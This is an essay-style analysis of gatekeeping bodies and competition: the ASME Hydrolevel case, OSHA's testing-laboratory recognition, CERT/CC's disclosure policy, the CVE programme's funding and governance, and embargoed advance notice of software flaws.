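A dispute over a boiler part showed the danger of leaving such decisions to industry experts. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a non-profit body with more than 90,000 members, published a boiler code that 46 states had adopted. Volunteers, many from the companies the code affected, wrote and interpreted it.

The code required heating boilers to have a device that cut off the fuel when the water ran low, because a boiler without enough water can overheat or explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In the mid-1960s a small competitor, Hydrolevel, began selling one with a time delay, and in early 1971 it won the business of the Brooklyn Union Gas Company, a long-standing McDonnell & Miller customer.

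John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. According to the Supreme Court's opinion, as published by Justia, James and colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, an executive at a boiler insurance company. James and Hardin then helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code, and worded it to get the answer no. Another McDonnell & Miller executive signed it. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, as they did with any such question, so he answered an inquiry he had helped draft. By treating his reply as "unofficial", he avoided showing it to the full subcommittee.

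ASME sent the reply on its stationery on 29 April 1971, signed by a staff member who had not checked it. According to the reply, the fuel must stop as soon as water fell to the lowest visible part of the gauge, and with a delay there was "no positive assurance" against a dangerous drop. That conclusion does not follow, because a device with a delay can be mounted higher. If water falls an inch a minute and the device waits 30 seconds, mounting it an inch above the mark stops the fuel while the water is still half an inch above the mark. But McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used the letter to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the code.

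Hydrolevel learned of the letter from a former customer and demanded a correction in March 1972. By the time the subcommittee considered the complaint, James had become its chairman. In its reply that June, ASME conceded that the code did not forbid time delays, but it also "confirmed the intent" of the original letter and ended with a warning that James had suggested. Customers remained wary. After the *Wall Street Journal* reported the story in 1974, ASME investigated, failed to discover James's part in the original letter and commended him for his forthright conduct. His role came out only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in March 1975.

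Hydrolevel sued under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. Before the trial, it sold everything it owned, except the lawsuit, for salvage value. McDonnell & Miller's owner settled for $725,000 and Hardin's employer for $75,000, while ASME went to trial and lost. An appeals court upheld ASME's liability but found the original judgment of about $7.5 million excessive.

In 1982 the Supreme Court also ruled against ASME, by six votes to three. Five justices relied on *apparent authority*, the rule that an organisation answers for people it puts in a position to speak for it, even if they are secretly serving someone else. Hardin's letter had hurt Hydrolevel because customers trusted ASME. ASME argued that it should be liable only if it had approved the conduct or if Hardin had meant to benefit it. The majority replied that the first test would reward ASME for not finding out what its volunteers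 did, and that the second was irrelevant because the harm to competition was the same whoever Hardin meant to help. Chief Justice Burger agreed with the result only because the jury had found that ASME ratified the conduct.

In his dissent, included in FindLaw's copy of the opinion, Justice Powell also defended private standards. ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, and one fraudulent answer had exposed the society to ruinous damages. Powell thought such a body had no adequate way to protect itself and might stop answering questions, leaving the public to learn about boiler safety by experience or pay for a new bureaucracy.

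ASME's response weakens this argument. After the dispute, it began publishing its answers to technical questions about its codes, and reviews before publication found some that needed correcting. This safeguard took little effort and would have let Hydrolevel see and contest the 1971 letter much sooner. The ruling did not bar safety bodies from rejecting a competitor's product. The Court noted that the case did not involve an honest interpretation with reasonable safety grounds. That distinction also matters for antitrust complaints about access to restricted AI models.

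### OSHA names two laboratories

OSHA's early rules accepted electrical equipment approved by a "nationally recognized testing laboratory". They gave UL and Factory Mutual, another laboratory with roots in fire insurance, as examples, but did not explain how other laboratories could qualify. Some rules were stricter, such as one requiring that fire extinguishers on trucks carrying explosives be approved by UL or Factory Mutual. In all, 23 provisions named one or both laboratories.

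Leonard Frier wanted his Baltimore company, MET, to compete with UL. *Lenny and Goliath* (1995), an account sympathetic to Frier first published in Compliance Engineering Magazine, says that MET applied to OSHA for recognition in May 1974, under a procedure the agency had published the year before. A month later OSHA proposed to revoke the procedure, but then neither revoked nor used it. The Federal Trade Commission complained twice in the 1970s that OSHA was limiting competition.

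MET sued in 1982, and OSHA settled the next year by promising new rules. In 1984 OSHA admitted that it had created an "OSHA-sponsored equipment testing duopoly" but missed its deadline for ending it. MET sued again in 1987, and a judge gave OSHA 120 days to finish.

Lobbying by UL does not seem to explain the delay, since its representative told a 1984 OSHA hearing, "We don't want to be singled out, named. Take it out." OSHA had been reluctant to pay for an accreditation programme, and its lawyer told the judge that protecting workers mattered more than one company's competitive interests. The two names stayed in the rules largely because only MET made removing them a priority.

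### Published criteria, and another temporary arrangement

OSHA's new rule, published on 12 April 1988, removed both names and let any laboratory apply. An applicant had to show that it could do the tests, checked products after approving them, was independent of their makers and users, and had a fair way to handle complaints. A consumer-affairs expert whom OSHA called as a witness had cited *Hydrolevel* to support the complaints requirement. Recognition covered specified products and lasted five years, and the public could comment on each application.

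OSHA gave UL and Factory Mutual, the two main laboratories, "temporary recognition" until mid-1993 without first making them apply. It feared that employers would be unable to buy approved equipment while it reviewed the two laboratories. MET, which received recognition in 1989, complained that it had to wait for OSHA's permission to add test standards or use its other sites, while UL could do both without asking.

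In July 1993 OSHA extended the two laboratories' temporary status, with no fixed end date, until it had decided on their applications. MET sued for a third time, and in February 1995 the court ordered OSHA to complete its review promptly.

By then OSHA's lead auditor had reported that some of UL's programmes, which let manufacturers do part of the testing, appeared to go beyond what OSHA allowed. But refusing to recognise UL would have disrupted much of the market. In March 1995 OSHA issued a broader interpretation that let laboratories use manufacturers' test data if the laboratories kept the final decision, and in June, seven years into an arrangement meant to last five, it formally recognised UL (Federal Register, 1995).

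OSHA had in effect adjusted its rules to fit the dominant laboratory, as one would expect from lock-in. But the new interpretation also applied to UL's competitors, and there was no proof that UL's programmes had endangered anyone.

### What competition changed

More than ten laboratories had OSHA recognition by 1995, and a 2017 note to In Compliance Magazine's reprint of *Lenny and Goliath* put the number at more than 15. *Lenny and Goliath* reports that prices fell and waiting times improved dramatically once manufacturers could get competing quotes. MET's certification staff grew from one person to 25 by 1992.

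UL's share seems to have changed much less. In 1988 OSHA estimated that testing under its rules was worth $70 million to $100 million a year. UL received $50 million, Factory Mutual $5 million and other independent laboratories $5 million to $10 million, and the rest went to laboratories affiliated with manufacturers. UL therefore had about 77% to 83% of the independent testing. The 1995 article put its share at no less than 80% of the market for certifying finished electrical products and well over 90% for components. These figures measure somewhat different markets, and the later ones are three decades old, but they suggest that opening the market to other laboratories helped customers well before UL lost much of its lead.

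Competitors also kept testing products to UL's standards. OSHA accepted standards approved by the American National Standards Institute, and UL had written many of those for electrical equipment, so a manufacturer that chose another laboratory could still have to meet a UL standard. But UL now needed OSHA's permission to expand its recognition, just as its rivals did. On 1 October 2019, OSHA published notices granting expansions to UL, MET and TUV Rheinland under the same rule.

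## Computer emergencies: the CERT Coordination Center and the CVE list

The US government has paid for two clearing houses for information about computer security. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) began in 1988 as an emergency team for the early internet. It still exists, but hundreds of other teams now do similar work. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE), which began in 1999, gives each publicly known software flaw a standard number. Hundreds of organisations assign the numbers, but the list still has one operator and one funder. In April 2025 the funder came within hours of letting the operator's contract lapse.

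### A team meant to be copied

On 2 November 1988, researchers at DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, began getting calls about slow computers all over the country. The cause was the Morris worm, a program named after the graduate student who wrote it. It guessed passwords, broke into machines and copied itself to others. The worm hit about 6,000 computers, according to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988*. FIRST, an association of computer emergency teams, says the internet had about 60,000 computers at the time, so the worm reached roughly a tenth of them.

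Two DARPA researchers, Bill Scherlis and Stephen Squires, spent 72 hours answering questions and coordinating the people at Berkeley and MIT who were trying to stop the worm. But the overall response was disorganised. FIRST's history describes isolated groups duplicating each other's work and producing conflicting fixes. Only a few thousand people worked in systems administration and security at the time, according to *Reflecting on the Internet Worm at 35* (2023), a retrospective from CERIAS at Purdue University. One of its lessons is that organisations can respond faster and better when they share information.

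Scherlis wrote a memo proposing a "National Computer Infection Action Team". On 14 November DARPA's deputy director for research ran into the head of the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded centre at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and they agreed to put the team there. DARPA announced it in December (on the 6th according to Claims Journal, though a surviving copy of the announcement is dated the 13th). The first emergency call came the night of the announcement, from a federal laboratory with an intruder in its computers, and the case took ten days.

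In its announcement, DARPA (1988) gave the team no end date and expected similar teams to follow. The team would serve researchers on the internet and act as a "prototype for similar operations in other computer communities". Two government bodies, the National Computer Security Center and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would lead the effort to start the others.

DARPA thought there were too many kinds of computer and network for any single organisation to keep enough experts on staff to respond alone. The Pittsburgh centre would therefore mainly connect people, including outside experts, site managers, companies and government officials. DARPA gave it no authority over other teams, and anyone with staff and money could start one without CERT's consent.

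### Why it did not stay the only team

The Department of Energy soon set up its own team, and more followed over the next two years, each with its own funding, purpose and group of users. Differences in language, time zone and technical conventions made it hard for the teams to work together, which became obvious when another worm, the Wank worm, struck in October 1989. In response, they formed FIRST in 1990, and its members came to include teams from universities, companies, governments and armed forces. More than 25 years after the Morris worm, Claims Journal counted 316 teams in 69 countries.

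The internet's growth is part of the explanation. By 2002 it had 150 million computers, 2,500 times as many as in 1988, and one office in Pittsburgh could not have taken all the calls. But CERT could in principle have opened branch offices and kept growing, as the Federal Radio Commission's successor did.

A better explanation is that emergency response has weak increasing returns, in Arthur's sense. A bank with its own team loses very little if a hospital uses a different one, and both may prefer people who know their systems and answer to them. The teams do need to share information, and FIRST gave them a way to do so without merging. Two teams can give conflicting advice, but the second does not drown out the first the way a second radio station on the same frequency would.

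In 2003 the new US Department of Homeland Security created another government team, US-CERT, which began sending free alerts to the public in January 2004. The Vindicator's *Homeland Security offers free alerts on Net attacks* reported that this put the government in direct competition with dozens of companies and organisations. In July 2002 congressional investigators had complained that an FBI centre issued most of its warnings when attacks were already well under way. They blamed weak analysis, fear of false alarms and too few staff.

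CERT/CC continued to operate alongside US-CERT. As Denny (2026) understood it in *Security issues are not discussed in this memo*, an exchange on an internet-history mailing list, US-CERT seems to have since become part of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within Homeland Security, while CERT remains a division of the Software Engineering Institute. CERT/CC's main remaining role as a gatekeeper is handling newly found vulnerabilities. People report them to the centre, which raises them with the companies whose software contains them and decides when to make them public.

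### The 45-day rule

For its first twelve years, CERT/CC largely decided for itself what to publish. It issued advisories only about flaws it considered particularly serious, according to IT World Canada's *U.S. centre steps up disclosure of security holes*. Software companies often prefer a flaw to stay secret until they have fixed it, and some are in no hurry to fix it. A centre that worked with those companies every week could easily have come to share their view.

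In October 2000 the centre gave up much of this freedom. From 9 October it would publish every vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed (CERT/CC, 2000). CNET treated the policy as a deadline for software companies, judging by its headline, *Security group issues ultimatum for bug patches* (Luening, 2000). The policy also bound CERT/CC, which could no longer keep a flaw quiet simply by doing nothing.

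The rule limits how long a flaw can be kept secret, and anyone who reported one can check whether the centre met the deadline. CERT/CC can publish earlier or later if attackers are already using the flaw, if the threat is especially serious or trivial, or if the fix requires changing an established standard. It also negotiates dates with companies "when required". These exceptions could make the deadline meaningless if the centre used them freely. But CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets out the 45-day rule in almost the same words.

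### Selling the head start

The 45-day rule set how long only insiders would know about a flaw, and within six months insiders' access was for sale. In March 2001, Krebs (2001) reported that the Electronic Industries Alliance, a trade association, was forming an Internet Security Alliance with the security experts at Carnegie Mellon. The new alliance launched on 19 April, according to the press release reprinted by International Information Programs (2001).

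Companies would pay $2,500 to $70,000 a year, depending on revenue, and would generally hear about new threats 45 days before anyone else, according to a news report quoted in *Cashing in on Vaporware*, a critical commentary. Six months later, eWeek's *Private Vigilance* gave the top fee as $50,000. Members also got security advice and assessments, and the alliance planned a seal certifying that a company's network was secure. CERT/CC had previously sent its confidential early warnings to the Defense Department and the General Services Administration, which provides services to other federal agencies.

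Some critics objected to the delay because taxpayers had funded the centre since 1988, yet the public would wait 45 days for warnings that a paying company could get at once. A small college might run the same vulnerable software as a large bank and have fewer people to defend it. Others thought the warnings weren't worth buying. Lantinga (2001), in *Government's CERT plans to sell early warnings on Web threats*, told fellow network operators that CERT was often weeks or months behind Bugtraq, a public mailing list where researchers posted flaws. If that was right, paying companies gained much less of an advantage than one would expect from the fees.

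The most damaging objection came from David Litchfield, who found flaws for the security firm NGSS and reported them to CERT. He learned that CERT had told government departments about some of his discoveries before patches were available, and said he had not known that the centre shared such reports with "people who pay for that privilege". *Security Flaw Finder Severs Ties with CERT* reports that NGSS would send CERT nothing more until the centre signed a binding promise not to give its paying sponsors early access.

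CERT's defenders said the press had misunderstood the deal. Linux Today's *CERT defends vulnerability info restrictions* explained that the alliance would collect the fees and CERT/CC would not take money directly. This defence is weak, because the alliance also sponsored the centre's operations. CERT/CC's manager, Jeff Carpenter, gave a better defence, saying it was public knowledge that the centre shared information early. He said it warned "anyone who can contribute to the solution" and with whom it had a "trusted relationship". According to *Secunia Moves to Displace CERT, SecurityFocus*, these recipients included software vendors, outside experts, sponsors and members of the alliance.

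Carpenter's test makes sense for a company that has to write the patch. It is harder to apply to a company that only uses the software, though a large user might help by testing a temporary fix. Membership also required a fee, and paying it was little evidence that a company could contribute.

Litchfield could retaliate because CERT/CC depended on volunteers to report undisclosed flaws. Its sale of early access gave those volunteers a reason to leave, and they could instead go straight to the software company or post to Bugtraq. The Danish firm Secunia was also setting up a rival service. The other federally funded clearing house faces much less pressure of this kind.

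### One number for each flaw

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, launched CVE in 1999 with federal sponsorship, according to MeriTalk. It was meant to give each publicly known vulnerability one shared identifier. Former CISA director Jen Easterly compares it to the Dewey Decimal System for library books. Without CVE, two security teams might not know whether they are discussing the same flaw.

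Companies can match their records of software flaws with less work if they share a single list. If 20 companies each kept their own catalogue, translating directly between every pair would take 190 tables (20 × 19 ÷ 2), and someone would have to update them all. If every company instead attaches a shared number to its entries, it takes 20 sets of labels, and a new company has to add only its own. This is a strong form of Arthur's mechanism, because a number is almost worthless to a company if nobody else uses it.

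A typical number is CVE-2024-43573, a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The first part gives a year and the second identifies the flaw. Numbering usually goes like this:

1. Someone who finds a flaw reports it to a *CVE Numbering Authority*, an organisation that can assign numbers for a certain range of products. This is often the company that makes the software.
2. The authority decides whether the report describes a separate vulnerability and, if so, reserves a number for it.
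3. When the flaw becomes public, the authority publishes a record that describes it and lists the affected products.
4. Security tools and databases copy the record, so that a company's scanner can match the flaw to the software it has installed.

If no other authority covers a product, the finder can ask MITRE to assign a number. The CVE Program also takes reports of numbers that have appeared in a public warning before their records are ready. Organisations called *roots* supervise the ordinary authorities, and a new authority can join under MITRE or another root.

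By September 2025 there were more than 460 numbering authorities, including software companies, government bodies and firms that run reward programmes for people who find bugs. They shared the work of numbering, but MITRE kept the central register and had the final say over operations, and CISA funded the programme. The US government has always been the programme's only funder, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads*, which praises the contribution but calls for other countries to pay as well.

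### What a numbering authority can refuse

Many security teams start from CVE entries when they decide what to patch, so they may miss a flaw that has no CVE number, even though it is just as dangerous as a numbered one and anyone can still write about it. This makes numbering authorities gatekeepers in practice, and many of them judge reports about their own products.

In June 2025 HeroDevs, a company that maintains software abandoned by its original owners, brought the programme's board an example. Attackers were exploiting flaws in the company's *fork*, or separately maintained copy, of one such platform. The flaws had no CVE records because the authority responsible for the original platform did not recognise copies. The minutes of the CVE Board (2025) show members disagreeing about whether to issue new numbers or add the information to old records. They leaned towards changing the policy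 and assigned a few members to work out how.

Authorities have made mistakes in the other direction too. In April 2025 the board heard about one that had assigned numbers to flaws that already had them, without following the affected projects' published security policies. After its root contacted it, the authority withdrew the duplicates and said it had fixed its process. So the hierarchy can correct errors fairly quickly when its members agree they are errors. The HeroDevs case was harder because the authority involved was following its own rules.

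### The funding scare of April 2025

The CVE program never had an end date, but MITRE ran it under a fixed-term contract with CISA. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension* (2025), the $57.8 million contract was due to end on 16 April 2025, and funding would stop unless CISA used its option to extend it to 16 March 2026.

On Tuesday 15 April, Yosry Barsoum, a vice-president of MITRE, warned the CVE board in a letter that the contract would expire the next day. He wrote that a gap in service would harm national vulnerability databases, security tools, emergency teams and "all manner of critical infrastructure". The letter was circulating on social media by the afternoon (MSSP Alert's *CISA Extends Funding for MITRE CVE Program* (2025)). Kent Landfield, a founding member of the board, learned of the crisis from social media,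 according to The Register's *Amid CVE funding fumble, 'we were mushrooms, kept in the dark'* (2025). MITRE told reporters that it would keep the website up but add no new entries after Wednesday (KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025)).

Late on Tuesday night CISA used its option to extend the contract by 11 months. It did not announce this until Wednesday morning, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). In the meantime, a group of board members announced that they were setting up a non-profit, the CVE Foundation, to take over the programme. The foundation's launch statement (CVE Foundation, 2025) said that the government did not intend to renew the contract, but CISA had already extended it. KrebsOnSecurity reported the launch at 11 a.m. Eastern time.

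The CVE Board met at 2 p.m. and heard that there would be no interruption. A CISA representative called CVE "an absolutely essential tool in America's cybersecurity arsenal" and claimed support "straight up to the top" of Homeland Security, according to the minutes (CVE Board, 2025). At 4.26 p.m., about a day after the scare began, KrebsOnSecurity added a statement from MITRE that it had the money to keep going.

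If CISA's account of the timing is right, the new foundation cannot have caused the extension, because CISA had signed it the night before. The public alarm might have, since it began several hours before the signing. CISA was facing deep cuts and had already ended several other contracts or let them lapse, so the threat to CVE was plausible. Several people told KrebsOnSecurity that this was not the first time the programme's funding had been in doubt until the last minute.

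The deadline had the form of a sunset clause but few of the benefits that Gersen describes. When a body is this hard to replace, an expiry date without an orderly review mainly causes panic. The deadline did not lead to a public review of whether MITRE was doing a good job or whether someone else should run the programme. Users learned of the decision about a day before it was due, too late to compare alternatives. Ending the programme would also have hurt the government's own agencies, which use CVE numbers in their warnings.

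### Rivals that still use CVE numbers

The CVE Foundation was the most direct challenge to the existing arrangement. Its founders had spent a year planning to move the programme to a non-profit because they worried about a global resource depending on one government. After the extension, they gave themselves the same 11 months to plan and set up a new system, preferably with CISA and MITRE (CVE Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions*). Their plan would have changed who ran the CVE list while keeping a single list.

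Luxembourg's computer emergency centre offered a more radical alternative, the Global CVE Allocation System (GCVE), which lets organisations issue identifiers without a central authority. The identifiers are compatible with existing CVE entries, according to CyberScoop's *CISA reverses course, extends MITRE CVE contract*, so users could keep 25 years of records. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, now has its own vulnerability database and identifiers, but the database is based on CVE numbers. The security company VulnCheck simply reserved blocks of CVE numbers in case the system stopped issuing them.

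All of these fallbacks build on the CVE numbers they might one day replace. This makes them much easier to adopt than a wholly separate list, which would help in an emergency, but it also shows how hard it is to leave CVE. Casey Ellis, founder of the security firm Bugcrowd, warned in a Register article by Lyons that competing schemes could lead to "split-standards" and defeat the purpose of having one reference for each flaw. Competition between electrical laboratories helped their customers because several laboratories could test to the same standard. Competing vulnerability lists would help in the same way only if they agreed on what counts as the same flaw.

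Control of CVE identifiers also matters for European law. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reported early discussions about amending the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products, to refer to an identifier managed by ENISA instead of CVE. Some Europeans did not want to connect their data directly to something the US government funded. ENISA said it remained committed to the CVE programme.

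CISA argues in *Mandate, Mission, and Momentum* that it should keep control of CVE because it answers to the American people, while private owners would face conflicts of interest and put "shareholder value over national security". This is a fair objection to selling CVE to a security company. It is a weaker objection to the CVE Foundation, which has no shareholders, although a non-profit that depended on donations from software companies might still hesitate to offend them. CISA's accountability to Americans also does little for users in other countries. CISA did say in September 2025 that it was looking at ways to diversify the programme's funding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Roadmap for the CVE Program*.

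### Secure funding and a secret contract

The next deadline, in March 2026, passed quietly. In January the CVE Board (2026) heard that there was no "funding cliff" and that plans extended well beyond March. Sources told CSO Online that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract and that CVE now seemed to have a protected place in CISA's budget. Pete Allor, a board member and co-founder of the CVE Foundation, said the programme had previously competed for leftover money. The foundation began to reconsider its plans, and Allor saw no reason for a struggle if the problem was already under control.

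Very little was disclosed about the terms of the new arrangement. One board member repeatedly asked to see the contract, and MITRE refused each time, citing legal protections. A request under the Freedom of Information Act had gone unanswered. The board has 24 members from companies, government and the wider security community, but its role is largely advisory. Its members are supposed to help guide the programme, but they do not know how much it costs or what MITRE has promised to deliver. Outsiders know about the refusals because the board publishes its minutes.

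A proposal reported in June 2026 would write CISA's role into law through the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). This could protect the programme from another contracting accident, but it would also make CISA harder to replace. In August, officials warned against rigid rules that would limit the programme's ability to adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). The board had made a similar point in January about an earlier draft from Congress. As far as its members knew, nobody had consulted the programme about that draft.

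### More flaws than the list can describe well

A more immediate problem for the programme is the growing number of vulnerabilities it has to catalogue. By mid-September 2026, the programme had published more than 67,000 new entries that year, about 260 a day. O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*, reports a forecast of 96,000 for the whole year and attributes the growth to AI-assisted research. The rise began earlier, however. Submissions to NIST's National Vulnerability Database, which adds detail to CVE records, increased by 263% between 2020 and 2025.

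Delegation helps with this load. If 460 authorities shared 96,000 flaws equally, each would handle about 209 a year, though the work is very uneven. Someone also has to check what each flaw does and which versions it affects, which is harder than assigning a number, and a poor record creates extra work for everyone who relies on it. NIST had already stopped adding detail to records for a time in 2024, which also caused an outcry.

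In September 2026 CISA published a plan for the programme's "Quality Era", with proposals on governance, participation, infrastructure and the content of records. Experts interviewed in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) mostly supported the plan's aims but doubted the details. Tom Alrich, who works on standard identifiers for software, said the plan would not fix the most important problem. A large and growing share of new records have no machine-readable name for the affected product, so a scanner cannot reliably match them to what a company has installed.

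CISA has to carry out this plan with fewer people and less money than it once had. Some experts have questioned whether it should keep the programme at all, and in October Lindsey Cerkovnik, who had helped oversee its work on software flaws, was preparing to leave after nearly six years (DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*). Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck told Starks that many of the plan's measures of success could already be calculated, but that nobody publishes the figures.

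## Advance notice of software flaws: who is told first, and for how long

An *embargo* is an agreed period in which only a chosen group knows about a vulnerability, so that its members can prepare patches. An *advance-notice club* is a closed group whose members regularly learn of flaws before the public does. CERT/CC and its paying sponsors formed one such club, but software makers and volunteers run most. These clubs can last for decades, even though each embargo ends within days or months.

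### How an embargo works

The Internet Systems Consortium (ISC) is a non-profit that maintains BIND, a program for name servers, the machines that turn names such as example.com into numerical addresses. ISC publishes its procedure, which it last revised in November 2026. For a serious flaw that attackers are not yet using, it works like this:

1. Someone reports the flaw privately. ISC confirms it and scores its severity, and a score of 7 or more out of 10 starts the process.
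2. ISC writes a patch, tests it and, when possible, asks the finder to test it too.
3. Three to five business days before publication, ISC's support customers receive a notice and the repaired code. The operators of the root name servers, at the top of the internet's naming system, also receive notice of flaws that affect them.
4. Up to 24 hours before publication, the people who package operating systems receive an email with a link to where the new code will appear.
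5. ISC publishes the flaw and the patch.

If attackers are already using the flaw, ISC drops this timetable and tries to release a fix within 24 hours.

Early notice matters because attackers can learn from a patch by studying what it changes. When Microsoft (2008) launched its own early-notice programme, it said attack code sometimes appeared within hours of its monthly updates. A vendor that hears about a flaw only on publication day leaves its customers exposed while it prepares a fix.

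Every vendor told about a flaw early could leak it. Suppose ten large vendors serve 80% of a program's users, ten medium-sized ones serve another 8%, and seventy small ones serve another 10%. Each has a 1% chance of leaking during the embargo, and a leak leaves all users unprotected.

| Vendors told | Users they serve | Chance of no leak | Users protected, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 90% | 72% |
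| 20 | 88% | 82% | 72% |
| 90 | 98% | 40% | 40% |

Giving the ten medium-sized vendors advance notice has no overall benefit, and giving it to the small ones does a lot of harm. Yet each small vendor's customers would be better off if the club added only their vendor. So excluded vendors have a good reason to complain even when the club is right to refuse them.

A shorter embargo eases the problem. If halving the embargo also halves each vendor's chance of leaking, telling all 90 vendors protects 62% of users instead of 40%, provided they all finish their patches in time.

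### The BIND forum: paying for a place

In January 2001, ISC, then called the Internet Software Consortium, proposed a members' forum in *PRE-ANNOUNCEMENT* (Vixie, 2001). It would be for companies that included BIND in their products, operators of the root servers and of top-level domains such as .com, and others at ISC's discretion. Members would pay a fee, encrypt their messages and sign a strong non-disclosure agreement. In return, they would get early warnings of flaws and private access to BIND's working code.

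The reaction was hostile. Seifried (2001), in *Paul Vixie interview and vendor responses*, counted 23 emails about the plan on the public mailing list Bugtraq, only one of them supportive. Vincent Danen of the Linux company MandrakeSoft objected to the fee and the secrecy agreement, and hoped that other programmers would start a free version of BIND. Seifried expected vendors outside the forum to take much longer to ship updates, which would leave more servers vulnerable.

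Vixie, ISC's chairman, replied that the forum took nothing away from anyone, since patches would stay free, CERT would still warn the public without charge, and root operators and vendors had been getting early notice since at least 1993. Vixie (2001), in *FREQUENTLY ASKED QUESTIONS ABOUT THE BIND-MEMBER FORUM*, also argued that simultaneous publication would favour attackers, who only have to run a ready-made tool while defenders prepare patches and notify customers. This is a good defence of early notice, but it doesn't explain why ISC should choose who gets it, and Vixie answered that question by quoting ISC's mission statement.

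The 2001 rules were at least meant to reflect the importance of each member's servers. An internet provider with 100,000 customer domains could join and pay, but would get no early warning unless it also ran a root or top-level domain. A provider with a million customer domains "may qualify", and US defence and security agencies were certain to qualify. Buying technical support from ISC was not enough by itself to qualify.

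The forum went ahead despite the protests. According to a notice that EliteSecurity reposted, dues were $50,000 for companies with revenue above $2 billion, $5,000 for smaller companies, $1,000 for universities and non-profits, and at least $100 for individuals. In a letter, Damas (2004), the forum's manager, offered members up to ten days' notice before CERT's announcement, depending on their membership level. Vixie had expected the notice period to be "a short few days".

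ISC still sells early notice of flaws 25 years after the first announcement. According to ISC's *Early Vulnerability Notification (EVN)*, every support subscription now includes about five business days' notice, under a non-disclosure agreement. The main way to qualify is therefore now to buy a subscription rather than to run critical servers, though the root operators are still included. People who get BIND free with their operating system are at the greatest disadvantage, because those who package it usually learn of flaws days after ISC's customers do.

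### vendor-sec and linux-distros: a closed list with public rules

Many organisations distribute their own versions of Linux, a free operating system. These versions, called distributions, share code, so one flaw can affect all of them at once. In early 1997 a group of Linux vendors set up a private mailing list, vendor-sec, partly to pass on CERT's advance warnings. Those warnings soon stopped, according to Openwall's *vendor-sec*, but members and outside researchers began reporting flaws to the list directly. Other open-source systems, large projects and individual security experts also joined, after each request was vetted by hand.

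The list ended in March 2011, after its moderator, Marcus Meissner, discovered that an intruder had broken into the server, probably in January, and had likely been reading members' email. In *Vendor-sec host compromised, shut down*, Meissner (2011) estimated that 80 to 100 people received the list's messages, so a member could always have leaked them too. After Meissner announced the break-in, the intruder returned and destroyed the server's installation. eWeek reported that Meissner decided not to revive the list.

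The break-in was probably not the only reason. In the same message, Meissner wrote that the closed list had become less useful because more projects handled their own flaws and a public list, oss-security, was active. Meissner asked oss-security, which was open to people outside the closed group, whether the group's benefits still outweighed the annoyance to those it excluded.

The open-source community decided to keep a closed channel but change its rules. Openwall, a security project, hosts the successor, linux-distros, and a companion list that includes other operating systems. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets out nine entry criteria. An applicant must have users outside its own organisation and at least a year's public record of fixing flaws within ten days of their publication. Openwall explains that a distribution that is slow to fix flaws would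 gain little from hearing about them a week early. An existing member, or an independent regular on oss-security, must also vouch for the applicant.

Applicants make their case on oss-security, where anyone can read the discussion. Openwall (2017) also invited public comments on the criteria. This openness makes the group much easier to challenge than the BIND forum, although newcomers still need a one-year track record and someone to vouch for them.

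Members may use what they learn only to fix their own distribution and, in rare cases, to protect its most essential servers. They cannot warn their customers or even the rest of their company. When the embargo ends, the person who reported the flaw must post enough detail on oss-security for non-members to fix it.

The rules cap embargoes at 14 days, with less than seven preferred. Openwall (2012) allowed up to 19 days for flaws reported on a Thursday or Friday, because the strict limit kept pushing publication to inconvenient days, but the cap is now back at 14.

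Outsiders can check how well the cap works because Openwall publishes the length of each embargo. From January to October 2026, Openwall (2026) recorded 139 reports, with a median embargo of 6.7 days and an average of 8.6. At least eight embargoes lasted more than 17 days, but some of these were less serious than their length suggests. Two of the flaws had appeared elsewhere within the limit, and the longest embargo, almost 58 days, concerned a report that was described as "AI slop" when it was finally posted publicly. The figures also show that ISC's three BIND notices in the first half of the year reached the lists between 27 and 43 hours before publication, slightly earlier than ISC promises in its policy.

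### Microsoft's programme: one company, several tiers

Microsoft's Active Protections Program, which began in August 2008, gives companies that sell security software details of flaws before Microsoft releases the patches. A member can use these details to update its products to block an attack before customers have installed the patch. A security company outside the programme starts that work when the patch comes out, so its customers may go unprotected for longer.

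Microsoft's *MAPP Criteria* describes the entry requirements as objective and measurable, and any security software provider can apply. But Microsoft reserves the right to decide on membership "in its sole discretion", which leaves a rejected company with few grounds for appeal.

New partners normally get guidance 24 hours before the monthly update. Those with a record of consistent participation and sharing information about threats can get it five days ahead, according to Microsoft. An earlier version of the programme also had an invitation-only tier. Rewarding a good record is a sensible precaution against leaks, but it also means a new security company has to compete for years against rivals that can get each month's guidance four days earlier.

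Information from the programme has leaked at least once. In March 2012, Microsoft (2012) found that attack code in circulation appeared to match information it had given its partners. Two months later it expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaking its non-disclosure agreement (Microsoft, *MAPP Update*, 2012). In 2021 Microsoft suspected at least two other Chinese partners of leaking flaws in its Exchange email servers before a global hacking campaign.

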